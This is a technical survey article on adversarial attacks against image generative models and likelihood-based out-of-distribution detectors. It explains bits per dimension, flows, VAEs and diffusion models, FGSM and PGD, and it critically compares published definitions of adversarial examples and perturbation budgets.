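# Adversarial Attacks on Generative Models and Likelihood-Based Detectors

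## Likelihood, density models and attacks on classifiers

A generative model of images learns from many example pictures to estimate how probable any given picture is. Engineers use such models to produce new images, compress image files and flag images unlike the training data, such as an anomalous medical scan. An adversarial attack is a deliberate, usually small change to a model's input that makes the model fail. Much of the research on these attacks concerns classifiers, which sort images into categories. An attacker can also target the probability that a generative model estimates, lowering it for a genuine photograph until a detector rejects the photograph, or raising it for a meaningless picture until the detector accepts the picture. Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019) carried out both kinds of attack on two well-known models in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*,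 and knew of no earlier work on the robustness of likelihoods.

### Density and bits per dimension

A colour image of 32×32 pixels is stored as a list of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue at 1,024 positions. A model can assign each possible list a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Many models instead treat the values as continuous and define a probability density $p(x)$, a function whose integral over a region gives the probability of that region. The density at a point is not a probability and can exceed 1. For example, a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 has density 10 throughout that interval, because 10 × 0.1 = 1. The joint density of 3,072 such independent quantities is $10^{3072}$.

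Logarithms make these numbers manageable. The likelihood score of an image is the log of the density that a trained model assigns to it, or a bound or estimate used in its place. Papers usually reverse the sign, take the logarithm in base 2 and divide by the number $D$ of pixel values:

$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}$$

A lower figure means that the model assigns the image a higher likelihood. At 3.4 bits per dimension, a 32×32 colour image has a negative log-likelihood of 3.4 × 3,072, or about 10,400 bits. Dividing by the number of dimensions makes large differences in likelihood look small. If two images differ by 0.1 bits per dimension, their totals differ by 307 bits, so the density of one is about $10^{92}$ times that of the other.

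*Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) interprets bits per dimension as the number of bits that a compression scheme based on the model would need for each colour value. Giving all 256 possible values equal probability requires 8 bits. In the paper's comparison on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 photographs, a single multivariate Gaussian needed 4.70 bits and the best network needed 3.00. These figures are for pixel values on a scale from 0 to 256. Dividing every value by 256 multiplies the density by $256^{3072}$ and changes 3.4 bits per dimension to −4.6, though the image and the model are the same.

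Continuous densities have another trap, since real pixel values are whole numbers. A model can place an ever thinner and taller spike of density on each whole number and so reach arbitrarily high likelihoods, even on test images, without capturing anything about pictures. The usual remedy, which Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, explain, is to add random noise $u$, uniform between 0 and 1, to each value and to fit the density $q$ to the noisy data. Integrating $q$ over the unit cube above a whole-number image $x$ gives that image a proper probability $Q(x)$, and Jensen's inequality (the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average) gives

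$$\int_{[0,1]^D} \log q(x+u)\,du \;\le\; \log \int_{[0,1]^D} q(x+u)\,du = \log Q(x)$$

So the average log-density of the noisy image is a lower bound on the log-probability of the stored image. Adding this noise is called dequantization, and according to *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) it is still standard practice. It can worsen the likelihood score. In experiments for *PixelCNN++* (2017), the same network settings gave 2.92 bits per dimension on whole-number pixels and 3.11 on noisy ones.

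A model can have a good likelihood and still generate unconvincing images. Theis and colleagues mix an excellent density $p$ with a useless one $r$ as $0.01p + 0.99r$, so 99% of samples are useless. Compared with $p$ alone, the mixture lowers the log-likelihood of any image by at most $\log 100$, which is 0.002 bits per dimension on a 32×32 image. Conversely, mixing a mediocre density with a component that reproduces training images can give convincing samples but mediocre likelihoods, so the look of a model's output is poor evidence about its likelihoods.

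### What each family of model can compute

Families of generative models differ in how fully they can compute $\log p(x)$, and an attacker can only optimise a quantity that can be computed. Generative adversarial networks, which are trained to produce images that fool a second network, give no likelihood.

An autoregressive model predicts the pixel values one after another and multiplies the predictions:

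$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{D} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

In the networks of van den Oord and colleagues, each factor is a list of 256 probabilities, one for every possible value, so the product is an exact probability and never exceeds 1. The network can score an existing image quickly because it computes all the factors in parallel, but it generates images slowly because it needs the earlier values to compute each new one.

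A normalizing flow sends the image through an invertible function $f$ to a latent vector $z = f(x)$ of the same length, whose density $p_Z$ is simple, typically Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the exact log-density of the image:

$$\log p_X(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

The determinant accounts for stretching. In one dimension, $f(x) = 5x$ spreads a tiny interval over five times its width, so the density at $x$ must be five times the density at $f(x)$. For thousands of dimensions a general determinant is very expensive. Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, avoid the expense with coupling layers. Each layer splits the values into two parts, copies the part $x_a$ unchanged, and rescales and shifts the part $x_b$ by amounts that depend only on $x_a$:

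$$y_b = t(x_a) + e^{s(x_a)} \odot x_b$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $s$ and $t$ are neural networks of any complexity, because undoing the layer never requires inverting them. The log-determinant is just the sum of the outputs of $s$. (Pope and colleagues let $f$ run from the latent vector to the image, which turns the plus sign before the determinant term into a minus.)

Variational autoencoders (VAEs) give up exactness. A VAE has a latent code $z$, usually much shorter than the image, with a simple prior density $p(z)$, and a decoder network that defines $p(x \mid z)$. The density of an image is an integral over all possible codes, $p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\,p(z)\,dz$, and for a deep network nobody can compute it. A second network, the encoder, therefore supplies $q(z \mid x)$, an approximation to the distribution of codes that could have produced $x$. Kingma and Welling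 (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, derive the bound from the fact that $\log p(x)$ does not depend on $z$, so that averaging it over $q$ leaves it unchanged. Substituting $p(x) = p(x,z)/p(z \mid x)$, then multiplying and dividing by $q$, splits it in two:

$$\log p(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{p(x,z)}{q(z \mid x)}\right]}_{\text{ELBO}(x)} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{q(z \mid x)}{p(z \mid x)}\right]}_{\text{gap}(x)\;\ge\;0}$$

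The first term on the right of the displayed equation is the variational bound, or evidence lower bound (ELBO). The gap is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the true posterior and is zero only when the two match. Reversing the signs gives $-\log p(x) = -\text{ELBO}(x) - \text{gap}(x)$, so the negative ELBO overstates the negative log-likelihood by exactly the gap.

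This makes evidence from attacks lopsided. If an attacker raises the ELBO of an image, the true log-likelihood must be at least as high as the new bound. If an attacker lowers it, the true likelihood may have dropped, or the encoder may simply have become worse at finding codes for that image, and the ELBO alone cannot tell the two apart. The bound has a second form, which appears in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013):

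$$\text{ELBO}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \text{KL}(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

The first term is high when the decoder can reconstruct the image from its code, and the second subtracts a penalty when the distribution of the codes differs from the prior.

Diffusion models add noise to an image little by little until nothing else remains, and train a network to reverse the process. In continuous time the noising follows a stochastic differential equation, $dx = a(x,t)\,dt + g(t)\,dw$, where $a$ is a fixed drift, $g$ sets the strength of the noise and $w$ is a random walk. Reversing it requires only the gradient of the log-density of the noisy images at each time $t$, and the network $s_\theta(x,t)$ learns to approximate that gradient. One such network defines two densities, as Song, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, explain.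 The first belongs to the images that come out of the random reverse process, and for it there is only a bound, much like the ELBO. The second belongs to a deterministic process, the probability-flow equation:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a(x,t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,g(t)^2\, s_\theta(x,t)$$

This is a normalizing flow in continuous time. A numerical solver can trace an image's path to noise and add up the changes in volume along that path.

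*Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), which named the equation, presents the resulting likelihoods as exact, but "estimate" seems the safer word. They are exact for the deterministic process, up to the solver's error, but that process and the stochastic one are sure to have the same density only if the network has perfectly learned the gradients of a genuine noising process. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) points out that otherwise there is no theoretical guarantee that a low training loss keeps the deterministic density close to the data.

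Published CIFAR-10 results mix all these kinds of number. The figures below come from van den Oord and colleagues, Dinh and colleagues, and *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*. Glow is a later flow than Real NVP, IAF-VAE is a VAE with a more flexible encoder, and DDPM is an early diffusion model.

| Model | Family | Bits per dimension | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
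| PixelRNN | autoregressive | 3.00 | exact, whole-number pixels |
| Real NVP | flow | 3.49 | exact density, noisy pixels |
| Glow | flow | 3.35 | exact density, noisy pixels |
| IAF-VAE | VAE | < 3.28 | variational bound |
| DDPM | diffusion | ≤ 3.70 to ≤ 3.75 | variational bound, whole-number pixels |
| DDPM | diffusion | 3.28 | probability-flow equation, noisy pixels |

The gap in the bound could be larger or smaller than the difference of more than 0.4 between the two DDPM rows, because the rows also differ in their treatment of the pixels and in which of the two densities they describe.

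### Attacks on classifiers

A classifier takes an image $x$ and outputs a probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for each label $y$, where $\theta$ stands for its learned weights. Training reduces a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ of the correct label. An adversarial example for a classifier is an image $x' = x + \delta$, very close to a correctly classified image $x$, that receives a wrong label. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, a paper about protecting paintings from imitation, write the search for one as a constrained maximisation, here in terms of $\delta$:

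$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Its meaning depends on the norm, the rule that measures the size of $\delta$, and most work uses one of two:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i} \delta_i^2} \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

An ℓ∞ limit restricts the change to each pixel value separately, while an ℓ2 limit restricts the total change and lets the attacker choose how to distribute it. If each of 3,072 values changes by 8 levels out of 255, the ℓ∞ size is 8 and the ℓ2 size is 8 × √3,072, about 443. Turning a single pixel from black to white has almost the same ℓ2 size, about 442, but an ℓ∞ size of 255. Neither measure is enough on its own to determine whether a person would notice the change.

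The standard attacks assume white-box access: the attacker holds the model's architecture and weights and can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. (A black-box attacker can only submit images and look at the outputs.) For a small perturbation the loss is roughly linear, $L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L$. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best move against this linear approximation is to shift every value by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. That is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Pope and colleagues credit to a 2015 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues:

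$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The predicted rise in the loss is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. An image has thousands of entries, so changes too small to matter one at a time can add up to a large effect.

A deep network is only roughly linear, and one big step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ instead and recomputes the gradient at each:

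$$x^{(t+1)} = \text{Proj}\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_{x^{(t)}} L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y))\right)$$

After every step, the projection returns the image to the permitted set. Under an ℓ∞ budget it clips each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original, and under an ℓ2 budget it shrinks $\delta$ to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer. Although PGD stands for projected gradient descent, the steps here increase the loss. A successful run proves that the model is vulnerable at that budget, but PGD searches locally and may miss the worst perturbation in the set, so a failed run is little evidence of robustness. The same procedure works just as well with a likelihood score in place of the classification loss $L$.

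### Thresholds and AUROC

A likelihood-based detector accepts an image $x$ if its score $S(x)$ is at least a threshold $\tau$. Otherwise it rejects the image as out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the data the model was trained on. The detector can make two errors, rejecting a genuine image (a false rejection) or accepting a foreign one (a false acceptance). Raising $\tau$ makes false rejections more common and false acceptances rarer. An operator might set $\tau$ so that 95% of genuine test images pass, which fixes the false rejection rate at 5%, but the false acceptance rate still depends on which foreign images the detector receives. An attacker tries to cause a false rejection by lowering the density of a genuine image, or a false acceptance by raising the density of a foreign one.

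To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the share of genuine images accepted against the share of foreign images accepted at every $\tau$. The area under this curve, called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic), equals the probability that a randomly chosen genuine image scores higher than a randomly chosen foreign one, with ties counting half. For example, if three genuine images have 3.1, 3.4 and 3.9 bits per dimension and two foreign ones have 3.6 and 4.2, the genuine image has fewer bits per dimension, and so a higher likelihood, in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83.

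A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the scores rank the images backwards, which happens with likelihoods. Pope and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Nalisnick and colleagues in which Glow gave foreign images higher likelihoods than images of the kind it was trained on, across a variety of common datasets. An AUROC also describes only the images in the test, so a detector could reach 0.99 against ordinary foreign photographs and still accept nearly every image that an attacker has optimised against it.

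## What counts as an adversarial example for a generative model

An adversarial example for a classifier has a simple description: a small change to the image changes the label. Generative models output densities, reconstructions and new pictures, and researchers have used the same term for attacks on all of these. Sun, Zhu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data*, a survey, define an adversarial example very broadly, as an input crafted to induce an unsatisfactory output. The output may be the right sort of picture at low quality, a picture that the attacker chose in advance, or simply a picture unlike the one the model should have produced. That leaves open how bad the output must be, and whether the input may itself look strange. A definition precise enough to test has to specify five things:

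- the source image $x$, from which the attacker starts
- the attacker's objective, meaning the quantity that the attack raises or lowers
- the permitted changes, usually a perturbation budget $\epsilon$
- the test of success, which decides afterwards whether the attack worked
- what people must still see in the changed image $x'$

The objective and the test are separate items because an attacker often cannot optimise the quantity that matters and has to optimise a related one instead.

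### Definitions in the literature

*Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) motivates its definition with a compression scheme. A sender and a receiver share a VAE to save bandwidth. The sender encodes each picture and transmits only the latent code, which the receiver decodes. The attacker has a copy of the VAE and cannot control the transmission, but can offer the sender a picture. For example, the attacker could post a picture on a web page that looks like a kitten to the sender but that the receiver's VAE decodes as a request to pay money into the attacker's bank account. The same attack could work on surveillance video that a system compresses and stores for later analysis.

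Writing $G(x)$ for the VAE's reconstruction of $x$, $d$ for a distance between images and $y_t$ for the class that the receiver should see, the attacker solves

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{ORACLE}(G(x')) = y_t$$

The oracle reliably distinguishes images of class $y_t$ from others. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) formulates the targeted attack on a classifier in almost the same way, but uses the classifier's own label for $x'$ instead of the oracle's label for the reconstruction. A VAE doesn't output labels, so the oracle has to be separate from the model. The classes can be any that the attacker cares about. For example, Kos and colleagues mention a forger who wants the same digit in a different handwriting.

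Their formula contains no perturbation budget. It selects the nearest image that reconstructs as the target, however far that is from the original, and the requirement that people still recognise the original class appears only in the accompanying text. If no image near a seven reconstructs as a zero, the formula may return an image that already looks like a zero, and reconstructing that image as a zero is no evidence of a fault in the VAE. In one test on photographs of house numbers, 11 of 12 attacked images reconstructed as the target, zero, but 2 of the 12 already looked like zeros before reconstruction, and 2 more could pass for either digit.

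Pope and colleagues fix the size of the change instead and look for the largest effect on the likelihood score:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \log p(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon$$

This gives a density-lowering perturbation of a genuine image. For the density-raising perturbation, they maximise the same quantity, starting from an image of uniform random noise. They compare both attacks with random changes to separate the effect of choosing the direction from that of disturbing the image at all. They report average bits per dimension over a test set and set no threshold for success. A few images with enormous values can raise the average a great deal while most remain acceptable to a detector, so the average does not measure the share of attacks that would succeed. They also write that the perturbed genuine images look normal to a human eye, but report no test with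 viewers.

In Definition 3.1 of Liang and colleagues, an adversarial example for a diffusion model with weights $\theta$ is a real image $x$ plus the perturbation

$$\delta = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\; p_\theta(x+\delta)$$

Since the logarithm is an increasing function, minimising $p$ and minimising $\log p$ give the same perturbation. The definition is therefore the density-lowering one of Pope and colleagues, applied to a different family of models. Liang and colleagues criticise that earlier work for assuming normally distributed data and for offering no general formulation. The first criticism applies to its theory of linear flows but not to its attacks on deep flows, which don't need that assumption. Liang and colleagues also use the attack for a different purpose and test it differently. A painter perturbs their own painting, and the attack succeeds if someone who gives the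 painting to a diffusion model gets poor imitations.

The table sets out these definitions in the order of the text.

| | Changed reconstruction | Lowered density | Raised density | Blocked imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source image | digit or face | genuine test image | random noise | painting or photograph |
| Objective | reconstruction of a chosen class | lowest $\log p$ | highest $\log p$ | lowest $p$ |
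| Permitted changes | smallest that works | at most $\epsilon$ | at most $\epsilon$ | at most $\epsilon$ |
| Test of success | class of the reconstruction | average score, no threshold | average score, no threshold | quality of later images |
| What people must still see | the original class | a normal image | not stated | the original picture |

### Differences from attacks on classifiers

A classifier attack is over when the label changes, but a reconstruction or a density has no label to flip. Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, point out that any change to a VAE's input will almost surely change its reconstruction at least slightly. A common way to define robustness for classifiers, as a region around the input in which the output stays constant, is then useless, because the region would nearly always have size zero. A VAE also samples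 its latent code at random, so even the same image gives a different reconstruction each time. They therefore use a criterion with two thresholds. A model $f$ is robust to $\delta$ at $x$ if

$$\Pr\big[\,\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 \le r\,\big] > \pi$$

Here $r$ is the largest tolerable difference between the two reconstructions, and $\pi$ is the required probability that the difference stays within $r$. Barrett and colleagues write $\epsilon$ for this probability. An attack succeeds if it violates the inequality. If $r$ is set below the usual difference between two reconstructions of the same image, the model fails the criterion even without a perturbation.

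A likelihood score is also continuous, and its natural threshold is the detector's $\tau$. Suppose a perturbation raises a photograph's score from 3.4 to 4.2 bits per dimension. A detector that rejects everything above 4.0 will reject the photograph, but one that rejects everything above 4.5 will accept it, so the attack succeeds only against the first. Likelihood attacks reported without a threshold show how sensitive a score is, but not how many wrong decisions result.

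Some attack objectives have no optimum. Kos and colleagues tried an untargeted version of one of their attacks, which pushed the latent code of the changed image as far as possible from the original code. They limited changes to the image only through a penalty in the objective, and the distance between the codes can always grow, so the optimisation normally failed to give a reasonable adversarial example. A classifier's cross-entropy loss is also unbounded, but the attacker can stop as soon as the label is wrong. A continuous output gives no such stopping point, so the attacker needs a hard limit on the perturbation. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) introduced the "maximum damage" attack, which caps the size of the perturbation and maximises the distance between the attacked reconstruction and the original image. Barrett and colleagues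 instead maximise the distance between the attacked reconstruction and the ordinary one, so that blur already present in a VAE's ordinary reconstructions does not count as damage.

Other objectives cannot be computed. The one used by Kos and colleagues requires an oracle, so in practice they substitute a classifier trained on the VAE's latent codes. Applying this classifier directly to the attacked image's code was a poor test. In one experiment on handwritten digits, it assigned every attacked image to the target class, though many did not reconstruct as the target digit. They therefore reconstruct the attacked image, encode the reconstruction and classify that second code. This brings the test closer to what the receiver would see, but the classifier can still make mistakes.

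Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compute $p_\theta$ in practice. Their algorithm raises the loss used to train diffusion models, averaged over random noisings of the image, and this loss comes from a variational bound, which can worsen without any fall in the density. Their test of success then measures a third quantity, the quality of imitations. They connect imitation to density through a condition $c$ that a model extracts from the painting, such as a description of its style, and through Bayes' rule:

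$$p_\theta(x \mid c) = p_\theta(x)\,\frac{p_\theta(c \mid x)}{p_\theta(c)}$$

They assume that the fraction is at least 1, which is plausible if $c$ describes $x$. But then $p_\theta(x)$ is only a lower bound on $p_\theta(x \mid c)$, so lowering $p_\theta(x)$ does not necessarily lower $p_\theta(x \mid c)$. The argument therefore does not establish that a painting with a low density is hard to imitate. The poor imitations are good evidence that the perturbation disrupts the tested imitation process, but weak evidence about the density in the definition.

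With imitation, the damage appears only in the model's later outputs. In the main experiment of Liang and colleagues, textual inversion uses 5,000 optimisation steps to turn each group of five images into a new "word" that the diffusion model can use in a prompt. The model then generates 50 pictures from each word. Liang and colleagues compare the generated pictures with the training images using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which rises as two collections of images become less alike, and precision, which falls. An attack on a classifier succeeds or fails on each image separately, but these two measures describe whole collections and give no result for a single painting. An average over thousands of pictures could therefore hide some paintings that the model still imitates well.

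The attacker may also be the image's owner, and the "victim" someone who wants to copy it. A person attacking a fixed classifier can see the model before choosing the perturbation, but a painter has to publish the perturbed picture first, and an imitator can then compress it, clean it or switch to another model. Liang and colleagues therefore tested their perturbations against JPEG compression and two other kinds of preprocessing. A painter also has stricter demands on appearance, since a faint, ugly texture may leave a portrait recognisable but still make the painter unwilling to exhibit it.

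Some attackers also don't fit the usual division into white-box and black-box. Some detectors of AI-generated images pass a suspect image through the autoencoders of known generative models and use the reconstruction error to decide whether one of those models made it. According to *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026), the autoencoder is in effect the classifier. In the detector's best case, its autoencoders include the one that generated the image. The attacker then already has the most important part of the detector but may not know which other autoencoders the defender uses, so neither label fits.

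### Noise and rare photographs

Pope and colleagues count a noise image with a high likelihood as an adversarial example, but Kos and colleagues exclude random noise and "fooling" images because these belong to no original class that a person could recognise. The exclusion makes sense for their compression scenario, in which the sender must want to send the image. If applied to detectors, it would leave out cases where a detector wrongly accepts a meaningless image.

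For a density-raising perturbation, the requirement on human perception should instead be that people still see something foreign to the training data. Otherwise an attacker could turn noise into a convincing image of a frog, and a detector trained on photographs of animals would be right to accept it. A small budget prevents this, because noise still looks like noise after each value changes by at most 8 levels out of 255. Pope and colleagues describe noise attacked at that budget as scoring on a par with genuine images. However, the attacked noise image at the start of their paper scores 4.2 bits per dimension, while genuine test images average 3.4 on their Glow model for CIFAR-10. Whether a detector would accept that image depends on a threshold that they do not set.

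A detector can also reject a genuine photograph because its scene is unusual. Suppose the photograph has 4.3 bits per dimension and the detector rejects anything above 4.0. Nobody has changed the image, so this is an ordinary false rejection rather than an attack, whether or not the model was wrong to assign it a low likelihood. Yet an experimenter who perturbs this photograph and checks only whether the detector rejects the result will record a successful attack. If the threshold passes 95% of genuine images, an attacker who does nothing has a success rate of 5% by this measure. The test should therefore count an attack as successful only if the detector accepts the source image and rejects the changed one.

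Published success rates do not always meet this standard. Kos and colleagues exclude source images that already belong to the target class, since these could count as successes even if the attack did nothing. But they measure untargeted success by comparing the class of the attacked reconstruction with the true class of the source, so an image that the VAE reconstructs wrongly without any attack can count as a success.

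### Large changes with the same output

*Adversarial Attack Type I* (2018) describes an attack on classifiers that reverses the usual recipe: the image changes so much that people see something else, while the classifier keeps the old label. The name comes from statistics, where a Type I error is a false positive. The familiar attack, with a small change and a wrong output, is then Type II. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Type I Attack for Generative Models*, carry the idea over to VAEs and define it by two conditions:

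$$G(x') = G(x), \qquad \|x - x'\| > \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the smallest change allowed rather than the largest. In their illustration, the VAE reconstructs a noisy, meaningless image as a clean handwritten "1". Exact equality is too strict a requirement for a continuous output, so in practice they count an attack as successful if the inputs differ by more than one threshold and the reconstructions differ by no more than another.

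The loss that they print for the attack on pixels has a puzzling sign. The attacker minimises

$$\|G(x') - x\| + \lambda\,\|x' - x\|$$

With a positive $\lambda$, the second term pulls the image back towards the original, although they intend it to push the image away. The formula matches their description only if $\lambda$ is negative or the plus sign is changed to a minus.

Their measurements fit the description. The figures below are root-mean-square differences per pixel, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The last column gives the VAE's ordinary reconstruction error on each dataset.

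| Dataset | Difference between inputs | Difference between reconstructions | Ordinary reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.611 | 0.059 | 0.099 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.270 | 0.021 | 0.036 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.308 | 0.029 | 0.040 |

On all three datasets, the attack changes the reconstruction by less than the VAE's error on ordinary images. For the faces, two face-recognition systems also classified the paired reconstructions as the same person.

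Sun and colleagues attribute Type II attacks to features that the model uses but an ideal observer would ignore, and Type I attacks to features that an ideal observer would use but the model ignores. They therefore expect defences against small perturbations not to help against Type I attacks. An encoder that compresses thousands of pixel values into a much shorter code has to give many different images the same code, so the existence of Type I examples is not surprising. The worry is that simple gradient steps from an ordinary image lead to one. A normalizing flow gives each image its own latent vector, but any number of images can still have the same likelihood score.

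A Type I example is not adversarial under Kos and colleagues' definition, because the original class is no longer visible in the input. Like a density-raising perturbation, it makes the model respond to a meaningless image as though it were genuine. But a Type I attacker starts from a genuine image and has to change it greatly, while Pope and colleagues start from noise and may change it only slightly.

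### Latent inputs that nobody sees

A GAN has no encoder. Its generator turns a latent vector $z$, normally a list of random numbers, into a picture. Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019), in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, attack the generator through this vector. They imagine a web service that lets users supply the input to a generator of, say, cartoon faces. An attacker who has the generator's weights searches for a vector that makes it produce pornographic or offensive pictures, which the service then displays on its pages. Access to the weights is realistic because such services often run the generator in the user's browser or use a public model.

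The attacker picks a target picture $\dot{x}$ unlike anything in the training data and minimises

$$d(\dot{x}, G(z)) + \rho(z)$$

The first term makes the output resemble the target. The penalty $\rho$ keeps the first few moments of the entries of $z$ (their average, their average square and so on) close to those of randomly sampled input, because the service may check the vector before using it. Pasquini and colleagues assume that the service tests whether the entries could have come from the proper random distribution, at a significance level of 5%.

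In the five-part scheme, this attack has no source image. The search starts from a random vector and may use any vector that passes the statistical test. Sun, Zhu and colleagues write in their survey that the crafted code should stay close to the original, but the penalty requires only that the code's entries have the right overall distribution. The test replaces recognisability as the condition on the input, because people cannot see anything in a list of random numbers. People look only at the output, where the attacker wants them to see the target.

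In every setting that Pasquini and colleagues report, 99% to 100% of the crafted vectors passed the test. A test at the 5% level should reject about one in twenty randomly drawn vectors, so the crafted vectors passed more often than random ones should. The test also ignores the order of a vector's entries, even though shuffling them would generally produce a different image, so it misses most of what determines the output.

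A vector that passes the test may still not produce the target picture. Pasquini and colleagues judged that generators trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN reproduced all 128 target pictures recognisably. Generators trained on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds did not, although their vectors passed the test just as often. GANs with another architecture, ResNet, also resisted the attack. Pasquini and colleagues measure output quality by the average squared error between the generated picture and the target and, like Pope and colleagues, set no threshold for success.

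An attack can use a GAN's latent vector without targeting the GAN. *Adversarial Attack Type I* searches latent vectors, but it uses the GAN only to generate images. Its target is a digit classifier or a face-recognition system that assigns the same identity to two visibly different images. Liang and colleagues similarly describe the work of Kos and colleagues as using generative models to mislead classifiers. This is a misreading, because Kos and colleagues target the VAE's reconstruction and use a classifier only to find and score attacks.

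## Perturbation budgets and what they guarantee about appearance

Most attacks on generative models rely on the assumption that a perturbation with a small norm does not change what people see in an image, but their definitions leave this assumption out. If it is false, an attack that lowers the likelihood of a photograph may have spoiled the photograph, and the low likelihood would not be an error.

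How good the argument is depends on what "still see" means. Papers often run three demands together:

- invisibility: a viewer cannot tell the changed image from the original
- preserved meaning: a viewer may notice grain or a tint, but describes the content in the same way
- acceptable quality: a viewer would still publish, buy or exhibit the image

An invisible change also preserves an image's meaning and keeps its quality acceptable. A visible change may do only one of these. Heavy noise can ruin a portrait but leave the face recognisable, while a skilful face swap gives an excellent portrait of somebody else. Someone who looks at an image before it reaches a detector usually has no original to compare it with, so an attacker targeting the detector needs only to preserve the meaning. A painter who publishes a protected picture needs acceptable quality.

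### What a budget permits

With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, the two common norms of a perturbation $\delta$ with $D$ values satisfy

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{D}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by 8 levels. On a 32×32 colour image, as in the earlier example, this shift has an ℓ2 distance of 1.74 when values are scaled from 0 to 1, about the same as turning one pixel from black to white. On a 512×512 colour image, which has 786,432 values, the ℓ2 distance is about 28.

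An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 28 and no limit on single values could instead turn a black 16×16 square of the large image white. In general, the ℓ2 equivalent of an ℓ∞ budget $\epsilon$ lets the attacker replace a fraction $\epsilon^2$ of the pixels with any values, here about one in a thousand. In a photograph, an area that small can contain a distant traffic light.

The average change per value that an ℓ2 budget allows also depends on the image's resolution. Spread evenly over the 512×512 image, a budget of 1.74 shifts each value by half a level, which can disappear when the file format rounds to whole levels.

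The budget limits only the worst case, and actual perturbations can be much smaller. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares several attacks on classifiers at a stated budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, PGD perturbations have an average ℓ2 size of 1.61, which is 93% of the maximum the budget allows, while those from one version of the paper's own attack average 0.17. Both have the same ℓ∞ size, 0.03. The maximum is also a useful check on published figures. The paper reports an ℓ2 size of 64.42 for PGD on ImageNet photographs, which at 8/255 would require a colour image nearly 1,200 pixels square. For the usual 224×224 input the maximum is 12.2, so the reported figure must be on another scale or come from a larger budget.

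Early work justified the ℓ∞ norm by arguing that a model should ignore changes too small for a camera or file format to record. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls this choice reasonable but arbitrary, because what people notice also depends on how many pixels change. The rounding argument also covers only changes much smaller than the budgets in use allow. Rounding to whole intensity levels removes changes of less than half a level, and a budget of 8 levels is 16 times that.

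### Small norms are not necessary

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, split the argument about norms into two claims. The first is that a small norm is necessary for similarity, meaning that every image that looks similar to the original is also close to it in norm. The second is that a small norm is sufficient, meaning that every image close to the original in norm looks similar to it.

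Two images can look similar even when the distance between them is large, and ordinary changes can produce such pairs. If the left half of a 32×32 picture is black and the right half is white, moving the boundary one pixel to the left turns one column of 32 pixels from black to white. The ℓ2 change is √96, or 9.8, more than five times the 1.74 above, and the ℓ∞ change is 1, the largest possible. If the picture consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, the same shift changes every value by 1, and the ℓ2 distance reaches its maximum of 55.4.

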